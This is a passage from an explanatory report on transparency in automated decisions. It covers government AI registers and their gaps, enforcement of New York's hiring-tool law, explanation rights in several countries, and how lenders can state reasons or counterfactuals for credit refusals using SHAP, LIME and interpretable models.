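Das and colleagues found that the entries describe what the technology can do but leave out much of what staff do with it, such as how much discretion they keep and how they handle uncertain results. They call this "visibility without contestability". They studied the entries, not the systems, so an institution may have good procedures that are missing from the register, but affected people can't use procedures they don't know about.

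### The British and European registers

The British government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. In a July 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark said the standard was mandatory for all government departments, and for arm's-length bodies (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers) if they serve or deal with the public. These organisations must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences public decision-making or interacts directly with the public, but private lenders and employers have no such duty.

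A senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its records. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), which compares the British register with China's, describes the British system as one in which organisations report on themselves without review or verification. But the full records are public, so outsiders can look for mistakes and ask for clarification.

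As the register grew, Parliament relaxed the rules on individual decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Deployers may now generally make significant decisions solely by automated means on any ordinary legal ground for using personal data, such as a legitimate business interest. They no longer need a contract, consent or a law that authorises the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

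For these decisions, Article 22C requires the deployer to give the person information about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement. People can still use the right of access to ask about the logic of a decision, but British courts don't have to follow the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in CK's case, because it came after Brexit. So a British lender can automate more refusals than a German one, and how much it must explain is less certain.

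The EU's AI Act creates a public database of high-risk systems. Developers must register each system with its purpose and a basic description of its data and logic. Public authorities must also register the systems they use, but private deployers don't have to. The database could show that a company sells a credit-scoring system without showing which banks have bought it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The EU did not postpone the section of the Act that contains the duty to register, but the duty applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so it raises the same dispute over timing as Article 86.

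### How complete the registers are

In March 2024, more than two years after the British standard was launched, its register held seven records, according to Computer Weekly. Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023) had listed 55 government tools by the previous October, almost eight times as many. Some of these may have been outside the standard's scope, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Only eight of the 32 organisations that answered a National Audit Office survey said they always or usually complied with the standard.

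The register has grown quickly since. It held more than 70 records in May 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, put the number at 125 in April 2026. By August 2026, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counted 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the benefits system, had six.

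The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every in-scope tool they had identified by March that year. It calls this "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. That is too strong, because the picture leaves out arm's-length bodies, tools adopted after March 2025, and any that departments failed to identify. The Public Law Project's figure is three years old, so it doesn't show how many tools are missing today.

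Canada's 409 entries, by the government's own count, include early projects as well as working systems. Das and Guha (2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*. They found that where a national and an international list covered the same country, the two overlapped only in part. The lists have different rules about what to include, but the partial overlap is still a good reason not to treat any of them as a complete count.

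Many governments publish no list of the AI systems they use. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey in which 35 of 36 countries used AI in government, but only three had a mandatory register of uses and ten had an optional one. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 58 per cent of countries had some framework for AI transparency, but only 18 per cent required disclosure of the government's own AI systems.

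In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that had legal authority to automate decisions, to see whether they disclosed doing so. Four did, in the information they must publish under freedom of information law. Two others probably automated decisions without disclosing it, judging by outside sources. The reviewers could not identify any automated decisions at the other 17. Some of those agencies may have had nothing to disclose, but the public cannot tell which.

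A separate Australian policy required most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI by February 2025. Six months later, researchers at a national research centre looked for statements from 224 agencies. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI* reports that they easily found 29, and that a deeper search brought the total to 101, or 45 per cent. The compliance rate is probably higher than that, because the policy recommended statements from some of these agencies but did not require them. But 72 of the 101 statements were hard to find, so they are of little use to ordinary claimants.

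### Looking for notices in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to private employers. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must tell them so, have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and publish the results. Violations carry civil penalties.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for these disclosures. The students found audit results from 18 employers and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no notice may use no tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Neither the researchers nor applicants can tell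 which from the outside.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the work of the city's enforcement agency between July 2023 and June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints.

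Relying on complaints was always likely to fail here. Applicants often don't know that an AI tool has screened them, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). People who don't know about a tool won't complain that an employer failed to disclose it. A regulator needs to be able to ask employers what software they use without waiting for a complaint. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

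### What a public record can do for one person

Few people will ever browse a register. In research for the British standard, members of the public wanted specialists to be able to examine the information for them, according to Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story*. A journalist who learns from a record that a benefits office uses a risk score can ask for its error rates and the contract. A legal aid lawyer with several clients in the same position can work out that one system affected them all. An affected person who knows the system's name can make a more precise access request.

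The records could be more useful if they included what an adviser would want to know before taking on a case. Das and Guha found that registers rarely collect information about appeals, risks, the legal basis for a system or outside evaluation. An agency could add a link to the appeals page with almost no effort.

A public record can't explain why one person was refused, because it is the same for everyone. Even if the invented lender published its whole formula, the applicant would still need to see their own file to check it for mistakes. Someone who has been refused also needs to know that the record exists and that it describes the system used in their case. A French law of 2016 addresses this by requiring public bodies to notify people when they have used automation in a decision about them. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, an essay on Schneier on Security, calls the law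 arguably the international gold standard. Any deployer with a public record can do something similar by naming the record in its refusal letters.

### Rights to an explanation in other countries

Brazil, China and South Korea all give individuals a right to ask about automated decisions, within their general data protection laws.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Important limit |
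|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect the person's interests, including credit and job profiles | The criteria and procedures used, and a review | The deployer can withhold trade secrets, and a human need not do the review |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | An explanation, and not to be subject to a solely automated decision | The article does not define what the explanation must contain |
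| South Korea, Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Fully automated decisions | An explanation or review, and in serious cases a right to refuse the decision | It excludes automated rulings that public agencies make under a separate administrative law |

Under an unusual Brazilian rule, the data protection authority may audit an AI system for discrimination if its deployer withholds information as a trade secret. The audit could reveal a pattern that no individual explanation would, though the applicant may still not find out why they were refused. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets out a general principle that affected people should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind an AI system's result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. That qualification would help a deployer whose model is too complex to explain, whereas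 American lenders must give specific reasons whatever model they use.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that people can get enough information to contest decisions made or substantially informed by AI systems that may significantly affect their human rights. The phrase "substantially informed" covers many cases where a human makes the final decision. But the convention places its duties on governments and lets each choose how to apply them to private companies, so someone refused a loan would still need a national law to use against the lender.

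## Giving the main reasons for a decision

A deployer that must give someone the reasons for a decision can produce them in two ways. It can use an interpretable model and take the reasons directly from the model, or it can use a model too complex to interpret and compute a post-hoc explanation. The developer usually decides between them when choosing the type of model, long before anyone has to explain a refusal to an applicant.

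### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case for the first option. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can never match a complex model perfectly, because if it did, the deployer could use the explanation instead of the model. If the two agree nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and an affected person can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

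An explanation can predict every result correctly and still give the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS relied on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all, only facts that correlate with it, such as age and criminal history.

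Complex models are also more prone to clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, so if clerks mistyped one entry in a hundred, well over half the forms would contain an error.

Developers usually defend complex models as more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth when the data are a table of meaningful features, such as a loan file, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more from understanding the results, which helped them find errors in the data.

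### How much accuracy is at stake

Later tests mostly support Rudin on tables of data. The strongest interpretable competitor is often the explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that this gives an exact explanation of every prediction, because the model is the sum of the features' contributions. For the invented lender, such a model might replace "4 × income" with a curve that rises steeply up to €40,000 and then flattens.

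*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six types of model on 40 datasets. It measured accuracy by AUC, which for a lender would be the chance that the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, averaged 0.9188, slightly ahead of two complex models, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on survey answers from 88,413 people. The explainable boosting machine matched XGBoost at 0.8430, while the best complex model reached 0.8440. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tried sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and also found explainable boosting machines among the leaders, though only for predicting quantities,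 which is a different task from predicting whether someone will default.

A deployer who wants a model that fits on a page gives up some performance. In the 40-dataset comparison, two more compact models scored 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points below the leaders, which might matter to a bank with millions of customers. An explainable boosting machine with 200 features has at least 200 curves, so a person can check any one of them but can hardly keep the whole model in mind.

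The most serious reply to Rudin concerns other kinds of data. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) argues that many fields can no longer choose an interpretable model, because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. But Leonelli also thinks post-hoc explanations are too unstable to support a challenge to a decision. A lender whose data are income, debts and payment records can still choose an interpretable model, and should have to show that a complex one is enough of an improvement to justify explanations that are harder to check.

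### Shapley values

A deployer that uses a complex model will probably explain a decision by feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the result. The usual method adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It assigns each feature part of the gap between the applicant's score and the score of a baseline, which is the person or group the deployer compares the applicant with.

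The calculation starts with the baseline's values and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time. Each switch changes the score. The size of the change may depend on which features have already switched, so the method averages over every possible order. For feature i, the share is

φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and S is any set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's score for a mixed person who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline's values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the change when feature i switches too. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i.

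The invented lender's formula is 500 + 4 × income − 2 × debt ratio − 40 × missed payments. The baseline is the average of all applicants, an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and 0.5 missed payments, which scores 620. Changing income to the refused applicant's 30 lowers the score to 540. Then changing the debt ratio to 40 lowers it to 520, and changing missed payments to 1 lowers it to 500. Changing the three inputs in any of the other five orders gives the same three drops, because the formula adds its terms. The shares are −80 for income, −20 for debt ratio and −20 for missed payments, and they add up to the whole gap of 120 points.

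The averaging matters when features interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to a person's risk only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. In half the orders, credit history switches before credit use and adds nothing, and in the other half it switches after credit use and adds the full 4. Its share is the average, 2, and credit use also gets 2.

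A letter with room for two reasons would name late payments and enquiries. But if the figure for credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the person's risk by 4, more than correcting either fact in the letter, and the person has no reason to check it. Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem. However, if either of two facts is enough to trigger a penalty, changing just one has no effect, so the letter would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking to use. A cautious deployer could calculate both and look closely at any fact that ranks near the top of only one.

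Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each share requires four sets S with three features, but more than 500 trillion with 50. SHAP, the software that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, therefore usually estimates the shares from samples. For features that have not yet switched, it uses values from a background set of past cases, often about 100.

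### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, approximates the complex model with a simple one near the applicant. The software invents a few thousand people who resemble the applicant, asks the model to score each of them, and gives more weight to those who are closest. It then fits a linear formula g to the scores by making this sum as small as possible:

sum over invented people z of weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

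Here f is the complex model. The numbers in front of the features in g are the explanation.

A plain version of LIME would recover the numbers 4, −2 and −40 from the invented lender's score and give the same three to every applicant. They show how fast the score changes with each feature, whereas Shapley values show how the applicant differs from someone else. Missed payments have the number that is largest in size only because one missed payment is a much bigger step than €1,000 of income, so the deployer has to put the features on a common scale before ranking them.

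The deployer also decides how much the people LIME invents can differ from the applicant. Suppose LIME explains the yes or no instead of the score, and invents only people with incomes of 28 to 32, debt ratios of 38 to 42 and at most one missed payment. The best of them scores 552, so the lender would refuse them all and LIME would find that no feature makes any difference. Rudin's objection that the explanation is a second, imperfect model therefore applies to LIME. It is a weaker objection to exact Shapley values, which are calculated from the complex model's own scores, although their dependence on the baseline is a weakness.

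### One applicant, two main reasons

Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with people who only just passed. On average, those people have an income of 32, a debt ratio of 13 and 0.05 missed payments, which gives a score of exactly 600.

| | Income | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's figures | 30 | 40 | 1 | Score 500 |
| Average of all applicants | 50 | 30 | 0.5 | Score 620 |
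| Shares against all applicants | −80 | −20 | −20 | −120 |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 13 | 0.05 | Score 600 |
| Shares against those who just passed | −8 | −54 | −38 | −100 |

Income is by far the main reason for the refusal if the applicant is compared with all applicants. If the comparison is with those who narrowly passed, debt is the main reason and income hardly matters. Both calculations are correct, and American credit rules allow both. The applicant's file, the formula and the refusal are the same in each case, but the applicant would look for better-paid work if the letter gave income as the reason, and would pay off a loan if it gave debt. Using an interpretable model doesn't avoid the problem, since this formula is already about as simple as possible.

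The second baseline is usually better for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the letter has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approved it, so it should compare the applicant with people close to the approval line. This also shows applicants where they fell short of the lender's requirements. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair and colleagues proposed comparing refused applicants with an approved reference person. Their method allows a reference on the approval line, but their illustration uses someone with a favourable value on every feature. Such a person may be far above the line, and the letter could then cite low income even if the applicant's income was high enough for approval.

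The main reason given for refusing an applicant can change with the choice of comparison group, even among people who narrowly passed. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated refusals and compared each refused applicant first with 50 people from everyone who had narrowly passed, and then with the 50 in that larger group who most resembled the applicant. The main reason differed between the two comparisons for 32 per cent of applicants. When they kept the comparison group the same but replaced the lender's fitted model with the true risks, the main reason changed for only about 7 per cent.

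In the most striking case, which Sudjianto and Burakov chose because it was extreme, the applicant had a serious late payment and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. Compared with the broader group, late payments accounted for 1.87 on the model's risk scale and credit use for −0.07. Compared with the most similar people, late payments fell to 0.61 and credit use rose to 1.14. Everyone in the second group also had a late payment, but on average they were using only 27 per cent of their credit. The case shows that comparing an applicant with similar people can understate the importance of whatever they have in common.

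### When the reasons change or disagree

Sampling can also change the main reasons given for a decision. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP several times on the same model and person. For one refused applicant, the top three reasons in the first run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, they were savings, the current account and credit history.

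How often this happens depends heavily on the data. On a large public credit dataset, with a neural network and the usual 100 background cases, the main reason differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the usual main reason ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that rankings change easily when several features have nearly equal shares. Explanations could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

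One recommendation is to run the method several times and report the spread. This is good practice for the lender's own records, but an applicant can't do much with a distribution of reasons. For the letter, it is better to use one fixed comparison group and mention reasons that are nearly tied. The group has to consist of real cases. When Hwang and colleagues replaced it with a compressed summary, results varied much less between runs, but the top three reasons often differed from those found with the full data.

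Retraining the model can also change the order of the reasons. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 versions of a model of credit card default. The amount of credit was the most important feature in 96 of them, but the order of features in the middle of the ranking varied. This suggests that the third or fourth reason in a letter deserves more caution than the first, although the rankings covered all customers together and so don't show how much any one person's reasons would change.

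Different explanation methods also disagree. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that LIME and the SHAP methods shared only six of their ten most important features on a well-known set of German credit data. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, note that there is no established way to settle such conflicts.

Tests of whether an explanation is faithful can disagree, so they don't always settle the question. One common test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the result stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with either a recent bankruptcy or unpaid tax, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only the bankruptcy passes the first test, since the bankruptcy is enough for a refusal. It fails the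 second because the unpaid tax would still lead to a refusal, so the applicant needs to hear about both.

### Hiding a reason

A deployer that wants to hide a reason can exploit LIME and SHAP, because both work by running the model on made-up people. Some of these people are unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a deployer could build a model that recognises them. The model might use race to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide made-up ones, and the explanation would then include only the harmless feature.

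A lender can hide a reason more easily, without a trick model, by choosing a suitable baseline. If the applicant and the baseline have the same value for a feature, that feature's Shapley share is zero. A lender whose model marks people down for their postcode could compare every applicant with people from the same postcode. Postcode would then never appear in a letter, even though all the shares would be correct. A reviewer could find this only by learning which comparison group the lender used and repeating the calculation with another. The lender should therefore choose the group before it sees any cases and keep a record of it.

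### What one explanation can tell you about a complex model

Even an honest and exact explanation may tell people less than they assume. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a result about this that they first published in 2025. Suppose you know what type of model the lender uses, but not which model of that type. When you learn your score, you can rule out every model that would have scored you differently. An informative explanation should let you rule out more. In symbols, let f be the lender's model, F the set of all models of that type and x₀ your file:

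F_predict = all models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all models in F_predict that would also have produced the same explanation for you

The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, for a random sample of other people, the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of scores than the models in F_predict. If both sets of models can always produce the same patterns, you learn nothing certain from the explanation about how the model would treat anyone else in the sample, even someone almost identical to you.

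For a small example, keep the applicant's debt ratio and missed payment fixed and vary only income. The score is 500 at an income of 30, and the explanation is that each further €1,000 adds 4 points. If you know that the formula is a straight line, you can work out every other score, such as 540 at an income of 40. But suppose the model may also have tiny wiggles:

score = 500 + 4 × (income − 30) − 0.5 × sin(16 × (income − 30))

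This curve is always within half a point of the straight line, but at an income of €30,000 it slopes downwards at 4 points per €1,000. An accurate report of that slope would suggest that earning more hurts the applicant, although an income of €40,000 still brings a score of about 540. If a curve can wiggle like this, its slope at one income can't be used to predict the score at other incomes.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP. It is informative about decision trees with a limited number of steps, but not about trees of unlimited depth. A deep tree can isolate the applicant in a tiny region and treat people outside it in any way, while the applicant's shares stay the same. SHAP remains uninformative about these trees even if the software calculates the shares exactly and the deployer gives explanations to any finite number of people. It is also uninformative about models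 that add up one curve per feature, if the curves may jump without limit. Each applicant then learns one point on each curve, whereas a deployer with an interpretable model can show them the whole curve.

The theorem concerns what a person can conclude with certainty, so it doesn't mean that most SHAP explanations mislead people. Real models are rarely as erratic as the theorem allows, and Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs. The shares are also still correct, so it remains true that the debt ratio lowered this applicant's score by 54 points compared with people who just passed. But if the model is complex, it doesn't follow that paying off the debt would restore those points, or that a neighbour with the same debts lost 54 points too. The refused applicant is likely to draw both conclusions unless the lender warns against them.

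### Explanation cards

As a remedy, the same research group proposes that whoever provides an explanation attach a card stating which conclusions the reader can safely draw (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*). To write the card, the provider has to test the model on cases similar to the person's, which the reader can't do.

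In one example, a doctor uses SHAP to interpret a model's prediction of heart disease for a 43-year-old patient. SHAP gives age a share of −0.22 in the prediction. The doctor might assume that similar patients have similar shares, that this patient would be at higher risk if older, or that risk generally rises with age. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. In one case, the shares for age rose from younger to older patients, but the model's prediction for the patient fell when the researchers increased the age and changed nothing else. Changing the age had also changed the shares of other features.

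The card therefore shows the shares for the 50 most similar patients and the range of changes in the prediction when only age varies. The doctor can read the chart in the obvious way only if that range is narrow. In models that add up separate contributions, each share depends only on its own feature, so the second and third mistakes can't arise.

A second card is for a loan applicant whom the bank advises to build up savings. It lists which of the applicant's other circumstances could change without spoiling the advice, and which could not. If the invented lender replaced its formula with a complex model, a card for its statement of reasons might read:

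> Your debts lowered your score by 54 points compared with people who only just qualified. For the 50 applicants most like you, this figure ranged from 5 to 70 points. Paying off your debts would not necessarily raise your score by 54 points.

Günther and colleagues think such cards could help developers give deployers usable information, as Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires, and help deployers give the explanations that Article 86 requires. They have not yet tested the cards on users, and they admit that the SHAP card is fairly technical. An applicant who reads the card above may doubt that the 54 points are useful. For some models that doubt is justified, and it is a reason for the lender to use a simpler model.

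### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A deployer choosing a post-hoc method can consult a ranking. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties that they think the Act requires. For Article 86, they grouped these properties under faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, the average of 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60. LIME got the lowest possible marks for stability and for resistance to manipulation.

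The scores are expert opinions. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised every one. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove legal compliance. For example, Anchors, which explains a decision by a short rule, came second with 0.68 despite getting the lowest mark for stability, because it got full marks for brevity, which counted as much as faithfulness. Brevity would hardly help a lender defend reasons that change from run to run.

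SHAP's marks in the ranking are based on exact calculation and a fixed model, so they don't reflect the changes between runs that Hwang and colleagues measured. The ranking also leaves out interpretable models that make the decision themselves, so it gives a deployer good reason to prefer SHAP to LIME, but no reason to prefer a complex model with SHAP to an explainable boosting machine.

### A checklist for the statement of reasons

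A deployer can defend its reasons if someone else could reproduce them from its records and get the same answer. Before sending a letter, it should be able to do the following:

1. Show that it compared the model with an interpretable one on its own data, and that any gain in accuracy was worth having.
2. Name the comparison group, which should normally be people who only just passed, and show that it chose the group in advance and uses it for everyone.
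3. Confirm that the reasons come from the same model version, data and threshold as the decision, or from the employee if an employee made it.
4. Combine features that describe the same thing, such as a credit card's balance, its limit and the percentage in use, into one reason that the person can check.
5. Repeat the calculation and get the same main reasons. If they change, use a larger sample or calculate the shares exactly, and mention any reasons that are nearly tied.
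6. Change each important fact on its own and see what happens to the score, in case a fact with a modest share would make a large difference if it turned out to be wrong.
7. Check whether any sensitive feature, or a stand-in for one such as a postcode, has a share of zero only because the comparison group has the same value.
8. Give the person's own figures, so that "missed payments" becomes "one missed payment, in March, on an account with Example Bank".
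9. Leave out any suggestion that improving the main reason will bring approval, unless someone has tested that on the model.
10. Keep the data, the model, the comparison group and the results for as long as the person can challenge the decision.

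## Saying what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for a refused applicant to get a different outcome, whereas a statement of reasons lists what lowered their score. As a counterfactual, the invented lender could write, "You would have got the loan with an income of €55,000 instead of €30,000, and everything else the same."

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what would have changed a decision about them. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just argued that the GDPR gives nobody a right to an explanation, and all three presented these counterfactuals as something deployers could offer anyway. They wanted people to be able to get one for any decision, favourable or not, whether or not a human took part. It would help people understand the decision,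 contest it, or get a better result next time.

### The search for the nearest approval

The software starts with the applicant's file, x, and looks for an altered file, x′, that gets the wanted score, y′, while differing from x as little as possible. It does this by minimising

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and d is the distance between the two files. The first term penalizes missing the target score y′, which is 600 for the invented lender, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The software raises λ until the altered file scores close enough to y′.

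The result depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature usually varies, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. Half of all applicants are within this distance of the median value.

Suppose the MAD is 12.5 for income and 10 for the debt ratio. Most applicants have no missed payments, so the MAD for missed payments would be zero, and the lender counts each missed payment as one unit instead. Raising the refused applicant's income from 30 to 55 reaches 600 at a distance of 25 / 12.5 = 2. Removing the missed payment and cutting the debt ratio from 40 to 10 also reaches 600, but at a distance of 1 + 30 / 10 = 4, so the search returns the higher income. If the lender's applicants had more similar incomes, with a MAD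 of 4, the first distance would be 6.25 and the search would return the changes to missed payments and debt ratio.

Squaring each term before adding them up heavily penalizes one large change, so the search spreads the change over many features. With the original MADs, the changes for the applicant would be about €13,900 more in income, a debt ratio 4.4 points lower and 0.89 fewer missed payments.

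Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the software gave some students a race value between the codes for black and white. After the researchers ruled that out, it gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4, on a scale that ends at about 4. With the MAD distance, it changed only the exam scores and, for the black students, their race.

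Those answers showed that the model's predictions for the black students depended on race. The answers for the white students did not mention race, although the same model had scored those students. A counterfactual can therefore prove that a feature mattered, but leaving a feature out does not prove that the model ignored it.

### Why lawyers and lenders like it

The search takes little computation, and versions of it work on almost any model. The result is also easy to understand. Huang and Grote cite psychological research finding that, at some point between the ages of five and twelve, children learn to reason about what might have been.

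Lenders also like the method because it lets them keep the model secret. Each statement reveals only one set of facts that would have led to approval, so a few statements are unlikely to expose a trade secret or help people game the system. Lawyers can use it to explain a decision without explaining the software, and the EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be a sufficient explanation in some cases.

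A counterfactual can also be checked against the lender's actual model, whereas LIME approximates that model with a simpler one. Anyone with access to the lender's model can enter the altered file and see whether the decision changes as stated. But a counterfactual is easy for the lender to provide partly because it discloses so little. Wachter and colleagues call it a minimal form of explanation, which can't show whether a system is fair and may not be enough where people need to know how the system works.

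### Who picks the counterfactual

The refused applicant has an income of €30,000 and owes €12,000, which is 40 per cent of that income. Several changes would have led to approval, but some obvious ones would not have.

| Change | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €55,000, debt ratio still 40 | 600 | Approved |
| Income of €48,000, debts still €12,000 | 602 | Approved |
| No missed payment | 540 | Refused |
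| No debts | 580 | Refused |
| No missed payment, and a debt ratio of 10 | 600 | Approved |
| No missed payment, income of €40,000, debts still €12,000 | 600 | Approved |

The first two rows differ because the basic method changes one feature and holds the others constant. If the applicant's income rose to €55,000, they would have to borrow another €10,000 to keep a debt ratio of 40. Wachter and colleagues defend treating features as independent because it suits finding mistakes in a file, where one wrong entry need not affect the others. But it gives the wrong figure for planning, so the lender should use the second row.

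The lender chooses which of these rows to tell the applicant about. A letter that mentions only an income of €48,000 leaves out the missed payment. If someone else missed that payment, correcting the record would reduce the raise the applicant needs from €18,000 to €10,000. A lender that wanted fewer disputes could tell everyone to earn more without writing anything false.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) makes a similar proposal. That still leaves the lender free to choose which ones, so it needs a rule:

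1. Fix the distance measure, and the limits on what can change, before seeing any cases, and use them for everyone.
2. Give the nearest approval first, then the nearest one that relies on different changes.
3. Continue until every fact that counted heavily against the person has appeared.
4. For any record that might be wrong, say what correcting it alone would do.

For this applicant, the rule produces the second and fifth rows, plus a warning that removing the missed payment would not be enough. With hundreds of features, the list would be too long, so the lender could stop after three or four and, as Huang and Grote propose, let people test a limited number of changes of their own.

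### Advice nobody can follow

The smallest change that would get an applicant approved may be one they cannot make. In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) describe a search on German credit data that recommended that an applicant change their age. Once they fixed age and limited the number of changes, the search recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period, which the applicant could request. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing such methods, similarly fixes sex and age group in its credit task and lets financial behaviour vary.

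The invented lender should specify how each feature can change and how long that takes, not only whether it is fixed or changeable. Its software might treat missed payments as changeable, but if they were recorded correctly, the applicant can only wait for the credit bureau to delete them.

Other facts can change while a person follows the advice. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a 32-year-old to raise their account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. Saving the money takes two years, and a complex model may treat a 34-year-old differently. People also assume that doing more than advised is safe. In another example from Günther and colleagues, working longer hours than the counterfactual specified led to another refusal. The explanation cards they propose would warn people about both problems. Their card for a loan applicant, for example, says that advice to save 100 Deutschmarks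 may fail if the applicant opens a checking account.

### Advice that raises the score but not the chance of repayment

Suppose a lender notices that people who pay their bills by direct debit usually repay their loans. It approves groups in which at least 80 per cent would repay, so it approves 100 applicants with direct debits, 90 of whom would repay. It tells 100 refused applicants to set up direct debits. They all do, but still only 60 of them would repay. When the lender retrains its model, it finds that 150 of the 200 people with direct debits repay, which is 75 per cent. It now refuses all 200, including the 100 it used to approve.

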